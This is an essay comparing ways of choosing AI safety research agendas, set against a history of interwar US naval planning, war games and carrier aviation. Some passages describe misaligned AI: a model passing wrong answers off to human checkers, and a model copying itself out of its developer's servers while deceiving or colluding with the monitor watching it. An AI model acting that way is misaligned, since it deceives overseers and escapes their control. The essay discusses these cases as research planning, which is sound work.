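# Lessons from concept-led military innovation for AI safety research agendas

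## Two ways to choose AI safety research

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A central part of it, AI alignment, tries to build AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The paper calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. For example, a misaligned model might give an answer it knows is wrong but that is polished enough to get past human checkers. If a controller overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, the paper classes this as a mistake, a kind of failure that ordinary testing should mostly catch.

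AI safety has many more open problems than people to work on them, so researchers need a way to choose. In concept-led work, they describe what success would look like, work out what would have to be true for it to happen, and do whatever research is missing. In capability-responsive work, they look at what AI models can do now, or will probably be able to do soon, and build defences against the dangers those abilities create. Most research groups do some of each, but they disagree about which should take priority when time or money runs short.

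Armed forces in peacetime have a similar problem. They prepare for a future war, partly with weapons that are still being developed, and they find out whether they prepared well only if the war comes. They have done this for long enough to leave a record of which choices worked.

### Terms from military planning

Doctrine is the officially taught way of fighting with the means a force already has. A manual on how today's tanks and infantry should move together is doctrine. An operating concept is a written proposal for how a force would solve a stated military problem, often with means it does not yet have. An example is a staff paper on how to cross a defended river with bridging equipment that is still being designed. A concept can be closed, a single authorised vision that all other work must fit, or open, a limited proposal that competes with others and invites refutation.

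A theory of victory is an explicit account of what success looks like and how a force would reach it. In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, a study of American strategy towards Russia and China, Brad Roberts (2020) draws on the dictionary to define it as "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means. Roberts explains that a planner can match all three without saying why the actions should produce the intended outcome, and a theory of victory supplies that causal claim. He finds one in Clausewitz: if military and political means together impose enough harm and risk on the enemy's leader, that leader will eventually prefer to settle.

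The term "theory of victory" entered strategic debate in 1979, when the strategist Colin Gray complained that the United States had no such theory for nuclear war and asked on what grounds anyone could then choose which weapons to build or how to use them. In *Winning the Next War*, Stephen Peter Rosen (1994) applied the term to peacetime innovation, arguing that armies and navies are not doomed to prepare for the previous war. According to a set of study notes on the book, Rosen holds that peacetime change happens when respected senior officers notice a shift in the security environment, form a new theory of victory, and translate it into new tasks for the force to learn and, crucially, into promotion paths for the officers who learn them. Rosen also distinguishes reform, which makes a force better at missions it has already accepted, from innovation, which changes its concept of operations,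 so a force that only reforms can become very efficient at the wrong missions.

Writers on AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions around AI, borrowed the phrase in the early 2020s. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, identifies two early attempts to classify the possibilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues described six scenarios for a good transition to transformative AI, and Räuker and Aird grouped theories of victory into five categories. Convergence Analysis also found far more published work on how AI could lead to catastrophe than on how the world might avoid one.

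"Victory" is an awkward word for AI safety. Frank Hoffman, another strategist, prefers "theory of success" for national strategy because its purpose is rarely to defeat an opponent. Roberts keeps "victory" for Russia and China because they are opponents with war plans of their own. By that reasoning, most of AI governance needs a theory of success. But Shah and colleagues treat the malicious user and the misaligned AI system as adversaries, so there is some basis for borrowing the military term.

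### The case for working backward

In *What Would Winning Look Like*, Singer (2023) recommended that a committee of the US Congress use this method, first asking what winning would look like, including to the enemies who fear it, and then working backward to its elements. Such advice reflects a worry that good equipment cannot make up for poor thinking. *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that a bipartisan commission concluded in 2018 that the United States could lose its next big war because it had not done the intellectual work, even if it had the right capabilities.

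Roberts adds that nobody can test a theory that stays implicit, and that such a theory may turn out not to exist. Without a theory, he writes, a strategy is "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope". The same reasoning applies directly to research. Once planners have written the theory down, they can test it in wargames and exercises, give it to a red team (people whose job is to find flaws in the plan), and show it to outsiders. Otherwise, they test it only by acting on it. Stigler (2025), writing for military educators, describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as Vladimir Putin testing a theory of victory.

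In a 2024 essay, Convergence Analysis gives the fullest account of what a theory of victory for AI should contain. The theory should have an endgame, which is the desired outcome, and a strategy, which explains how to reach it.

The endgame is "existential security", a state in which the risk of AI causing human extinction or something comparably permanent is negligible and stays that way. A low but constant risk is not enough, because it accumulates. As the group pointed out in an earlier post, a risk of 1% a year gives a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, chance of catastrophe over a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance reaches the same 63% after a thousand years. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance levels off at about 18%. An endgame therefore needs risk that keeps falling or starts out very close to zero. Convergence Analysis adds that an endgame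 should keep humanity's options open, because a safe but miserable future that nobody can undo would also be a failure.

The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It must also be prescriptive, telling people what to do, so "we get lucky and progress stalls" does not count. The whole theory should be robust to different assumptions about how soon powerful AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, and how hard the technical safety problem is. Probably no single plan is that robust. Convergence Analysis expects a robust theory to be a set of conditionals, with different endgames and strategies for different conditions. That is sensible, but it reintroduces the capability-responsive approach, since somebody has to keep watching AI systems to find out which condition holds.

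The essay examines three candidate endgames and declines to choose between them.

- A moratorium. States agree to hold AI development below some threshold indefinitely, and enforce the limit by controlling access to computing power. Humanity could lift it later, so options stay open. The trouble is that it needs a degree of global coordination without precedent, among states and companies with strong reasons to cheat.
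- An "AI leviathan". One well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces the limit on everybody else. This deals with the cheating. But the builders must have solved the control problem first, and any error they make in the design could be permanent.
- Defensive acceleration, which takes its name from a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and developers push defensive technologies so that they stay ahead of offensive ones. No technology is off limits forever. Companies chasing profit have little reason to keep to the right order, however, and it can be hard to tell in advance which side a technology will favour.

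Writing options down like this lets other people find mistakes in them. For example, Convergence Analysis says a leviathan is not worth building if the first powerful system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed unaided. The better comparison is between the chance that the system's goals are sound and the chance that the moratorium holds, assuming that a sound system can enforce the limit and that failure is equally bad either way. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30% and the chance that a moratorium works is 20%. Following the rule would mean giving up a leviathan that would succeed 70% of the time for a moratorium that would succeed 20% of the time.

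The essay's own historical example is less encouraging. After 1945, several eminent people proposed endgames for nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Teller argued for world government, and Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force disarmament on other countries. Governments adopted none of these proposals. The world drifted into mutual deterrence, which fails the existential security test because it depends on leaders behaving rationally. Yet this arrangement, which few would have picked as an endgame, has lasted for decades, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Convergence Analysis can fairly answer that decades are not long enough. Still, the case shows that stating a theory of victory does not ensure that anyone with power will follow it.

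Strategists also object to the concept of a theory of victory because political leaders define victory vaguely, plans rarely survive bargaining within a coalition, and a country can win a war but fail to secure a good peace. Roberts accepts much of this and therefore requires a theory of victory to cover the peace that follows. Requiring an AI endgame to keep options open likewise makes the plan account for what comes afterward.

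#### Many ways to lose, one way needed to win

AI safety researchers also commonly argue for working backward because humanity must block every path to failure but needs only one path to success, so it makes more sense to pick a successful outcome and aim for it. Convergence Analysis makes a milder version of this argument by analogy to chess, where a beginner can either memorise every opening trap separately or learn one standard arrangement of pieces that avoids most of them.

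The argument is logically weaker than it sounds. A path to success is a series of steps that must all hold, and it includes blocking the failures that could interrupt it. A moratorium that stops new training runs while thieves copy an existing dangerous model has not succeeded. There are many possible paths to failure, but each also needs all of its steps, so breaking any one step stops it. A complete list of paths to success and a complete list of paths to failure would therefore describe the same set of good futures. Neither approach is always more likely to work. A plan with five independent steps, each 80% likely to hold, succeeds about 33% of the time, while blocking ten independent failures with 95% reliability each works about 60% of the time. If the reliabilities were swapped, the plan would be more likely to succeed.

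The argument for working backward still holds in one respect, which is that overlooking a path to failure can be fatal, while overlooking a path to success only loses an option. Nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could go wrong, so measures that also block unforeseen failures are very valuable, and a working moratorium might be one. The chess example works because a solid arrangement protects a beginner against traps they have never seen. But a step missing from the chosen plan is just as fatal as a failure missing from the list. The argument therefore supports broad protective measures, however they are found, much more than it supports working backward in general.

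### The case for responding to capabilities

Shah and colleagues argue that rules and safeguards introduced too early often reduce a technology's benefits without reducing its harms. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe. For most risks, they therefore recommend a strategy of "observe and mitigate". Developers release the technology in stages, watch for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and then aim stricter measures at the harms they find.

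This cannot work for harms so severe that even one occurrence is intolerable. The Manhattan Project physicists could not set off a bomb to see whether it would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to rule it out by calculation. AI developers preparing for severe harms face what Shah and colleagues, following the first International AI Safety Report, call the evidence dilemma. They have to start work on a defence before there is clear evidence of the capability that makes it necessary, but work that starts on thin evidence is more likely to produce something infeasible, disproportionate or unneeded.

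Shah and colleagues work on a risk now if researchers can see how the capability behind it might arise from plausible improvements to current systems. Otherwise they wait for more evidence, which may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better defence. In 2025 they chose to work immediately on misuse by criminals, autonomous AI agents, and AI systems that do AI research much as human researchers do. They deferred AI systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), goals that drift as a system learns on the job, and superintelligence. These choices can go out of date. For example, they deferred goal drift partly because models' reasoning while in use then looked much too weak to cause it, so somebody has to keep checking whether that is still true.

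The rule depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities do not make large jumps as long as inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. If that is true, a deferred danger should become visible before it arrives. But they explicitly do not assume that progress will be gradual over calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a feedback loop of accelerating progress.

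Warning time is the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the moment a defence must work. Responding to capabilities is a sound policy for a given danger only if the warning time is longer than the time it takes to design, test and install the defence. Continuity means there will be visible steps on the way to a dangerous capability, but acceleration could compress those steps into a few months. In response, Shah and colleagues prefer "anytime" measures, which developers can add quickly to the way they already train models, and they expect AI to speed up safety research alongside everything else. They admit that nobody can predict whether automated research will help safety as much as it helps capabilities, which seems the weakest point in their case. Even if safety research keeps pace, some defences depend on treaties or new factories, which faster research does little to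 speed up.

Mark Xu's *Defusing AGI Danger* makes a different argument for starting from danger. It opens with a bomb about to go off. Somebody who works backward from "nobody gets hurt" may decide to defuse it, realise that this takes training, and end up looking for a class in bomb disposal. Xu suggests asking why the explosion would hurt anyone. The timer reaches zero, current flows into the explosive, fragments fly out, and they hit unshielded people nearby. Each step is a chance to intervene, and moving the people away takes no expertise. Xu argues that concrete disasters are easier to describe than concrete successes, and that people who work backward from success tend to fixate on one route.

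Xu then applies the method to an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argues that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, that the systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will by default conflict with human wishes, and that the systems will gain control of humanity's future. Xu considers the first claim and the conclusion hard to attack, because economic incentives so strongly favour building and deploying such systems. The two claims about goals look weaker, and breaking them down yields six research questions. One is how to build training environments that do not reward goal-seeking, and another is how to make alignment hold despite small errors in specifying a goal. Most of the six match lines of research that already existed, which suggests that the method can at least reconstruct a reasonable agenda.

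Xu's method differs slightly from DeepMind's because it reasons from an imagined disaster, while Shah and colleagues reason from the capabilities they can foresee. If the story of disaster is mistaken, so is the work that follows from it. Xu acknowledges this and a larger limit. For somebody who thinks AI will go badly unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise, disrupting one story should be only slightly reassuring, like finding no bug in the first ten lines of a thousand-line program. Xu says that such a person does better to work backward from success. Part of the disagreement about method is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is by default.

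### Work that pays off in many scenarios

A middle position is to favour work that helps several theories of victory, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening the organisations that work on governance. Convergence Analysis would do this when no theory is clearly best, and would commit fully to one theory or a few compatible ones only if such work runs out. Its earlier post describes the AI company Anthropic reasoning this way about a single unknown, the difficulty of technical safety. Anthropic planned to develop methods for making AI systems safer and for measuring how safe they are. If the problem is easy, the measurements would confirm that the safety methods work, and if it is close to impossible, they would provide evidence of the methods' failure to convince everyone else.

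How much to spread effort across approaches depends partly on how value grows with effort. In the comments under Xu's post, readers discussed someone who gives one approach an 80% chance of being right and another 20%. One reader proposed that research has logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. If *x* is the share of effort spent on the approach with probability *p*, the expected value is *p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*). This is highest where *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *p*, so effort should be split 80 to 20. With constant returns, all the effort should go to the more likely approach. Much the same is true of projects that are worth nothing until complete. Splitting is probably right for early research, where people learn the most in the first few months, and probably wrong for something like a treaty that fails unless every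 major power signs.

Work that seems "useful in many scenarios" can also advance one theory of victory while setting back another. For example, concentrating AI development in the United States might make a later pause easier to enforce, but some ways of concentrating it would also speed it up.

### The same danger, two research agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on technical alignment until 2023 and then turned towards policy. Its governance team's agenda is a clear example of working backward. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, ask what each would need to end well, and arrive at about 400 research questions.

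| Scenario | What happens | Risk of losing control of AI, as Barnett and Scher rate it | One of the questions they derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, then use it | Low | How many AI chips could governments not quickly locate and monitor? |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | High | How would the project recognise that its strategy is too dangerous? |
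| Light-Touch | Private companies lead, with little government intervention | High | How can developers protect model weights from theft? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Medium | How long would a country need to make its own AI chips? |

The derivation is easiest to follow in the scenario they favour, in which the world is able to halt dangerous AI development for years, possibly decades. Each research question comes from a way this plan could fail. A halt holds only if governments can detect violations, and for that they need something to count. Specialised chips are a good candidate, because advanced training needs many of them and the supply chain is concentrated. So somebody has to find out where the chips are and how many would escape a search. Better algorithms also keep lowering the number of chips that a dangerous model needs,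 so somebody has to track that trend and look for other means of control in case chips stop being useful.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt to the other three scenarios, which they call reckless, because they think alignment may take decades to solve. A reader who thinks alignment is easier will find parts of the agenda much less urgent, but other parts would still matter. Barnett and Scher mark which scenarios their most important questions bear on. Trends in the computing power that frontier models need matter in all four, while the detailed design of the Off Switch matters in far fewer. An agenda built by working backward can therefore identify the work that somebody in the middle position would want.

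A capability-responsive team would produce a different list by a different method. For Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), the company's alignment researchers each described open problems they thought important, and the editors sorted them into categories. The resulting list, which they call a "tasting menu", includes measuring what models can do, checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

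Both groups worry, for example, about a misaligned model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. Barnett and Scher ask what the world would do next, including who could shut down a system running on machines around the world and whether each data centre has more than one independent way of being switched off. A capability-responsive team would start with the model on its own servers, not with a census of chips. It might set a second AI system to screen everything the model reads and writes, have a red team prompt or retrain the model to attempt an escape, and count how many attempts get through. Anthropic warns that this monitor may fail in exactly the cases that matter, because the watched model has tricked it or is colluding with it. Shah and colleagues would also restrict the model's access, as a security department does with an employee it does not trust.

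The team with the monitor has a great advantage because it can soon find out if the monitor doesn't work. There could be no evidence capable of refuting an Off Switch design for years, because the only tests short of an actual halt are wargames and argument. But a monitor protects only the developer that installs it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one company adds safeguards against misuse and its rivals do not, an attacker can use a rival's model. The chip census addresses that problem.

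### Four questions for each case

How well each approach works depends on conditions that vary between programmes, such as how much warning there was and whether anyone could test the plan, so argument alone can't show which is better. Four questions help identify these differences in both the military and AI cases.

1. What problem did the concept answer? Rosen's distinction between reform and innovation applies here, since a force can solve the wrong problem very well.
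2. What work did people derive from it? A concept that would have led to the same research and equipment anyway was decoration. In MIRI's agenda the link is easy to trace, from a halt to detection to chips.
3. What test could have overturned it? Exercises and red teams count only if somebody could have lost. For capability-responsive work, the equivalent is evidence that a danger had arrived sooner than the warning time allowed for.
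4. Who had the authority and money to change course? A test that goes badly changes nothing if the people who see the result cannot cancel a contract or move staff to other work.

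## War Plan Orange: amphibious landings and carrier aviation, 1919–1943

War Plan Orange was the American plan for a war with Japan, named after the colour planners used for Japan. Navy and Marine Corps officers worked on it throughout the interwar years, and two programmes developed around it. The Marines worked out how to land troops on a defended shore and the Navy worked out how to fight with aircraft carriers, neither of which American forces could do in 1919.

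### Working backward from a blockade

The planners had a full theory of victory, which Friedman (2017) sets out in *Winning a Future War*, an official history of the war games at the US Naval War College. Japan had few natural resources and depended on seaborne trade, so the United States could win by cutting off that trade. A blockade would require many small warships based on islands near Japan. The Japanese battle fleet could overwhelm those ships, so the American fleet had to destroy or neutralise it first. To do that, the American fleet had to cross the Pacific, and planners assumed it could set out only after war had begun.

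The hard part of War Plan Orange was getting the fleet across the Pacific. The peace settlement after the First World War had given Japan a mandate over island chains between Hawaii and the Philippines. A 1922 treaty barred the United States from fortifying Guam, so war game players usually assumed that the island would fall at once. The United States also had no yard in the western Pacific that could properly repair a battleship holed below the waterline.

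Officers of the time often measured battle fleets by Lanchester's square law, under which fighting power grows with the square of the number of ships. Until 1936 the United States had 15 battleships to Japan's nine, which gave it an advantage of 225 to 81, or nearly three to one. But Japan could use aircraft, submarines and destroyers to attack the American fleet on its way to battle. If these attacks put six battleships out of action, the two fleets would be equal.

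For years the planners hoped to send the fleet straight across the Pacific, a scheme they called the "through ticket to Manila". Army officers studying at the War College apparently told their naval classmates that the Philippines could not hold out until the fleet arrived, but nobody changed the plan. In 1933 the students played the crossing as a long campaign game, which ended in disaster for Blue, the American side. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman writes that the evaluator's comments on this game led the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, to revise the plan. Under the new plan, the fleet would advance in steps, seizing islands as bases, which is broadly what it did in 1943–45.

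This is one of the clearest cases of a test overturning part of a concept. The planners kept the blockade as their goal but gave up the route. The Army students had already made the essential objection, but the Navy was persuaded only after naval officers lost their own fleet in a war game.

### Landing on a defended shore

A step-by-step advance required somebody to capture the islands. Earl Ellis, a Marine Corps officer, described that job in 1921 in a secret 30,000-word study, *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia*. General John Lejeune, the head of the Marine Corps, approved the study that July. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pete Ellis Amphibious Warfare Prophet* (1977), it became central to the Corps's plans for a Pacific war. Ellis died mysteriously in 1923 while on a reconnaissance mission in the Japanese-held Caroline Islands.

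In Soneson's (2024) less romantic account, the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised on policy and ship design, pressed the Marines to take up this work, as did Ellis's own superiors. The Corps needed a specific mission because Congress was sceptical about funding it. Ellis's study was still perceptive, but these pressures help explain why the idea outlived him. They gave the Marines a reason to pursue it even in years when war with Japan looked remote.

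Progress was slow at first. The Marine Corps Association's *The Legacy of J.C. Breckinridge* recounts that from 1921 to 1929, Marines ran rudimentary landing experiments between stints guarding the US mail and patrolling in Central America. In the late 1920s the Joint Board, which coordinated Army and Navy planning, formally assigned landing operations to the Marines. Work on doctrine then moved to the Marine Corps Schools at Quantico, Virginia.

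#### What the Marines took from Gallipoli

Marines had gone ashore in Nicaragua, Mexico and Haiti, but Roads to the Great War (2025) points out that Americans had no experience of large landings against opposition. The main modern example the officers at Quantico could study was Gallipoli, where Allied troops landed on an Ottoman peninsula in 1915, failed to break out and eventually withdrew.

*Progress and Purpose*, a U.S. Marine Corps history of the Corps's development, quotes the British Rear Admiral L.E.H. Maund, who thought the plan had imagination and strategic promise. He blamed its failure on poor technique, unsuitable equipment and a lack of belief in this form of warfare. These faults could all be fixed, so on this reading the defeat gave the Marines a list of problems to work on rather than a reason to conclude that such landings no longer worked. Colonel E. B. Miller, second in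 command of the Schools, was impatient to start. In September 1932 he wrote, in capitals, "WE MUST KNOW; THE NAVY MUST KNOW".

The Marine Corps authorised a board to write a landing manual in October 1931, with at least one naval member, according to *Development of Medical Doctrine for Amphibious Warfare*. The board was slow to produce one, and in November 1933 the Marine Corps Schools suspended classes to get the manual written. The Corps then created the Fleet Marine Force, a standing force for landing operations, before the *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations* appeared in January 1934. Andrews (2017), in *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia & Tentative Landing Operations Manual*, traces the manual's ideas back to Ellis.

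Friedman doubts that any of this work would have happened without the 1933 game. The dates suggest that the game mattered less than that, because the Marines already had the mission and a board to write the manual before it was played. But the Navy did not yet need them, and the game probably changed that. Capturing islands on the way was a side issue while naval planners believed in the through ticket, but once they gave it up, their plan depended on the Marines.

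#### Boats, tractors and Tarawa

The Navy and Marines tested the methods in Fleet Landing Exercises, which became annual, and revised the text as they went. The U.S. Navy (1938) replaced a tentative 1935 manual with *Landing Operations Doctrine* and ordered holders of the old version to burn every copy.

The Marines wrote their doctrine before they had the boats to carry it out. *Progress and Purpose* lists this among the Schools' achievements, and there is a good case for this. Two of the most important machines came from civilian inventors. Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder, made shallow-draught workboats that could run up on a beach and back off again. Donald Roebling had built a tracked amphibious vehicle to rescue people in the Florida swamps. Because the Marines had already worked out how to get men and supplies from ship to shore, they could see how to use these machines and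 what changes the designs needed.

The method faced a severe test in November 1943 at Tarawa, an atoll in the Gilbert Islands. The water over the coral reef surrounding the landing beaches stayed too shallow for the landing boats. Amphibious tractors could crawl across the reef, but there were too few of them, so many Marines had to climb out there and wade a long way to shore under fire. The Marine Corps had first wanted the tractors mainly to carry supplies, but the assault on Tarawa depended on them.

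The manual itself was also at fault. Hemler (2020), in *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them*, credits the interwar planners with dealing with landing craft, logistics, communications and the evacuation of casualties, but finds that they neglected how to control naval guns and aircraft together in support of the same landing. The 1934 manual explained what each should do but had too little on coordinating them. *Peninsular Lessons for Atoll Warfare*, by contrast, praises the manual's treatment of naval gunfire and calls the victory at Tarawa a validation of American doctrine. The two judgements are compatible, since the Marines took the island by the method they had developed and then revised it considerably before the next landings. Peacetime exercises were probably a poor way to find this weakness, because nobody can safely fire live shells just ahead of their own troops and there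 is no enemy to survive the bombardment.

### Carriers in the war games

The Pacific crossing also created the need for carriers. The naval treaties limited Japan's ships but not its land-based aircraft, which Japan could fly from the islands it held. An American fleet heading west would have to bring its own aircraft. In 1919 the US Navy had no carriers. The British had invented the carrier during the war, and nobody knew what aircraft would be able to do in ten years.

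The Navy tested its ideas in exercises at sea and in war games. The large exercises, called Fleet Problems, set opposing fleets against each other. *To train the fleet for war* (Nofi, 2010) describes 21 of them between the wars. In the war games, held at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, students commanded imaginary fleets under detailed rules. The rules fixed how quickly aircraft took off and landed, how often bombs hit, and how much damage a ship could take, and staff revised them as reports came in from the fleet. The exercises could show whether a technique worked with actual crews, but they were short and used only ships the Navy owned, while the games could cover a whole campaign and include carriers that did not yet exist.

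A game played in early 1924 shows how players could learn something they had not set out to learn. Blue had to get a convoy of oil and supplies from Guam to its fleet in the Philippines, and Orange planned to stop it with a night torpedo attack. Each side had one carrier. Blue also put fighters on its 19 tankers and on its battleships. Orange soon realised it needed control of the air first, and sent 12 bombers against the Blue carrier. Fighters waiting to land helped shoot down eight of them. The next day Blue beat off another attack, but its carrier could not land its fighters fast enough, and 17 ran out of fuel and ditched. Blue finally found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and wrecked the flight deck, leaving the Orange aircraft in the air with nowhere to land.

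Another game, for the class of 1925, set two large American carriers against six small British ones with about the same total number of aircraft. The American side dropped roughly twice as many bombs and knocked out four British carriers, but it lost control of the air because both of its own were knocked out and Britain still had two. Players learned to strike first and with everything they had, because they might not get a second chance.

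### Reeves and the *Langley*

Captain Joseph Reeves, a gunnery specialist, almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the 1924 game, and afterwards ran the War College's tactics department. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, mostly those on USS *Langley*, a small experimental carrier that carried eight planes.

*Langley*'s crew used to land one aeroplane and take it down to the hangar by lift before landing the next. Reeves had them push each aircraft to the front of the flight deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aeroplanes from the one landing. Pilots had reason to dislike this, because they were now landing towards a row of parked aircraft on the orders of an officer who was not a pilot, and there were many accidents.

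The gain was large because landing time limited how many aircraft a carrier could use. A carrier that launches more aircraft than it can recover before their fuel runs out will lose the rest. If aircraft can stay up for two hours, the most a carrier can operate is 120 divided by the landing interval in minutes.

| Source of the figure | Minutes per landing | Most aircraft recoverable in two hours |
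|---|---|---|
| *Langley*, December 1925 (ten aircraft landed and stowed in 35 minutes) | 3.5 | 34 |
| War game rules when Reeves took command | 2 | 60 |
| *Langley*, August 1926 | 1.5 | 80 |
| War game rules, 1933 | 0.5 | 240 |

At half a minute per landing, fuel no longer limited how many aircraft a carrier could operate, and deck space mattered more. Reeves raised *Langley*'s complement from eight aircraft to 14 and planned for 28. A photograph from March 1930 shows 24 aircraft on its deck. Parking on deck also let American carriers carry more aircraft than fitted in the hangar, whereas other navies treated hangar space as the ship's capacity. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese carriers.

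Friedman credits the games with inspiring all this, and the order of events is consistent with that. A player who had watched 17 fighters ditch because they couldn't land quickly enough would have reason to care about landing intervals. But Friedman acknowledges that nobody recorded what Reeves thought of those games, so the connection is an inference.

#### What the Fleet Problems changed

*Langley* first joined a Fleet Problem in early 1925. Its aircraft had only a limited defensive role, according to Sea History (2022). Reeves wanted to show that this was too cautious, and drove the crews hard in the 1926 exercise. By 1927, *Langley*'s aircraft had a larger but still supporting role. They were regularly escorting convoys and hunting submarines in the Fleet Problems, according to a U.S. Navy account.

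The 1929 exercise, Fleet Problem IX, mattered more. Two huge carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, had just joined the fleet. The Navy had converted them from unfinished battlecruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty. The rules for the games credited ships of this kind with about 80 operating aircraft, ten times *Langley*'s original complement. *Saratoga* made a successful surprise air attack on the Panama Canal, although the defenders had more fighters. Officers saw for the first time what a fast carrier could do away from the battleships.

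The raid also exposed a mistake that the games had contributed to. Players kept running out of aircraft, so the War College had argued for as many flight decks as the treaty allowed. In 1927 the General Board planned five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. The designers of the first, *Ranger*, gave up speed and armour to fit in more aircraft. After Panama, speed looked indispensable. The War College, after several more years of games, now argued for larger and better protected ships. The General Board agreed in 1931, and the next two carriers were *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. The Navy had laid down only one of the five small carriers by then, so the mistake produced one mediocre ship instead of five.

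The games did better on damage. Under the 1923 rules, two 100-pound bombs could wreck a flight deck, and only a shipyard could repair it. Players lost carriers this way so often that Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, who studied carrier design at the college, asked for a deck that crews could repair. *Ranger* and its successors had light wooden decks over steel, and builders found that a crew could patch one by spiking steel plates over the holes. *Enterprise* fought in nearly every Pacific carrier battle partly because its crew could make such repairs at sea.

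Some ideas that worked in the games failed elsewhere. Players made good use of a cruiser with a short flight deck, and Admiral William Pratt, a former president of the War College who became Chief of Naval Operations, championed it. In 1934 Reeves, by then commanding the whole fleet, objected that a 200-foot deck would restrict flying "to an intolerable extent", and nobody ever built one. The rules of the games also overrated anti-aircraft guns and torpedo bombers, and the gamers never found a realistic way to represent combat between aircraft. Students had far more time to think than commanders have in battle, which may help explain the Navy's trouble with night actions in the Solomon Islands in 1942–43.

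### Who controlled the aircraft

Reeves's protector was Rear Admiral William Moffett, who headed the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) reports that the bureau had its own money for dull but necessary equipment, such as engine starters and arresting gear, which therefore did not have to compete with battleships for funding every year. It also reports that Moffett cultivated Congress and the press, accepted a high rate of damaged aircraft in peacetime, and looked after junior officers' promotion.

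Congress also helped by requiring the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, in a law that van Tol dates to 1925 and others usually date to 1926. Young officers could now fly without ruining their careers. The law also drew in older officers from outside aviation, who qualified by taking aviation courses, as Reeves had done before it was required. William Halsey entered the War College as a destroyer officer, left wanting aviation training, and later commanded carriers in the Pacific.

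Britain, by contrast, merged its naval air service into the new Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1918, when it led the world in carriers. Officers who wanted to fly joined the RAF, where believing in strategic bombing helped them advance. The Royal Navy lost nearly everyone who might have done for it what Moffett and Reeves did for the US Navy, and it did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939. Each aeroplane built for a carrier meant one fewer for the bomber force, and the RAF consistently opposed increasing the number that carriers could hold. For most of the period the Royal Navy had more carrier tonnage than the US Navy but far fewer carrier aircraft. With so few orders, British manufacturers had little reason to develop good naval aircraft.

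RAF control was only part of the problem. British naval officers had a clear concept of what aircraft were for. Aircraft would find the enemy fleet, help bring it to battle, and then direct the battleships' long-range guns. Van Tol thinks the concept's clarity left little room to question it, and the Royal Navy had no equivalent of Newport where officers could do so. Friedman reports that students at the Royal Naval College in the 1930s heard a single lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of the course.

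British carriers were also built for a different war. The later ones had armour over their hangars because the British expected heavy air attack in the Mediterranean and European waters. When US officers inspected HMS *Illustrious* under repair in Virginia in 1941, they admired the armour. They were told that the American design carried more than twice as many aircraft and had a deck the crew could repair, which suited a long Pacific campaign. The British armour proved useful late in the war, when it kept out kamikazes like those that set American hangars on fire.

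Japan's navy, like the US Navy, kept its own aircraft, and it built excellent carriers. But it trained too few pilots to replace heavy losses, and its carriers lacked decks that crews could quickly repair. Control of the aircraft therefore doesn't fully explain why the United States was better prepared. Friedman's explanation is that Japanese officers prepared for a single battle, while the Americans had spent years playing out the whole campaign and had seen how fast it used up aircraft and crews. Three navies are a small sample, and Friedman and van Tol are not independent sources, since van Tol's article is based on a study that Friedman co-wrote.

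### The admirals still wanted battleships

Most officers in the interwar US Navy, including those at the War College, regarded the battleship as the centre of the fleet until 1941. In May 1931, the General Board listed supporting the battle line first among the uses of a new carrier. After the 1939 Fleet Problem, battleship officers accused Ernest King, who commanded their side's carriers, of fighting a "private war" against the enemy's carriers. King answered that unless he did, the battleships would get no air support.

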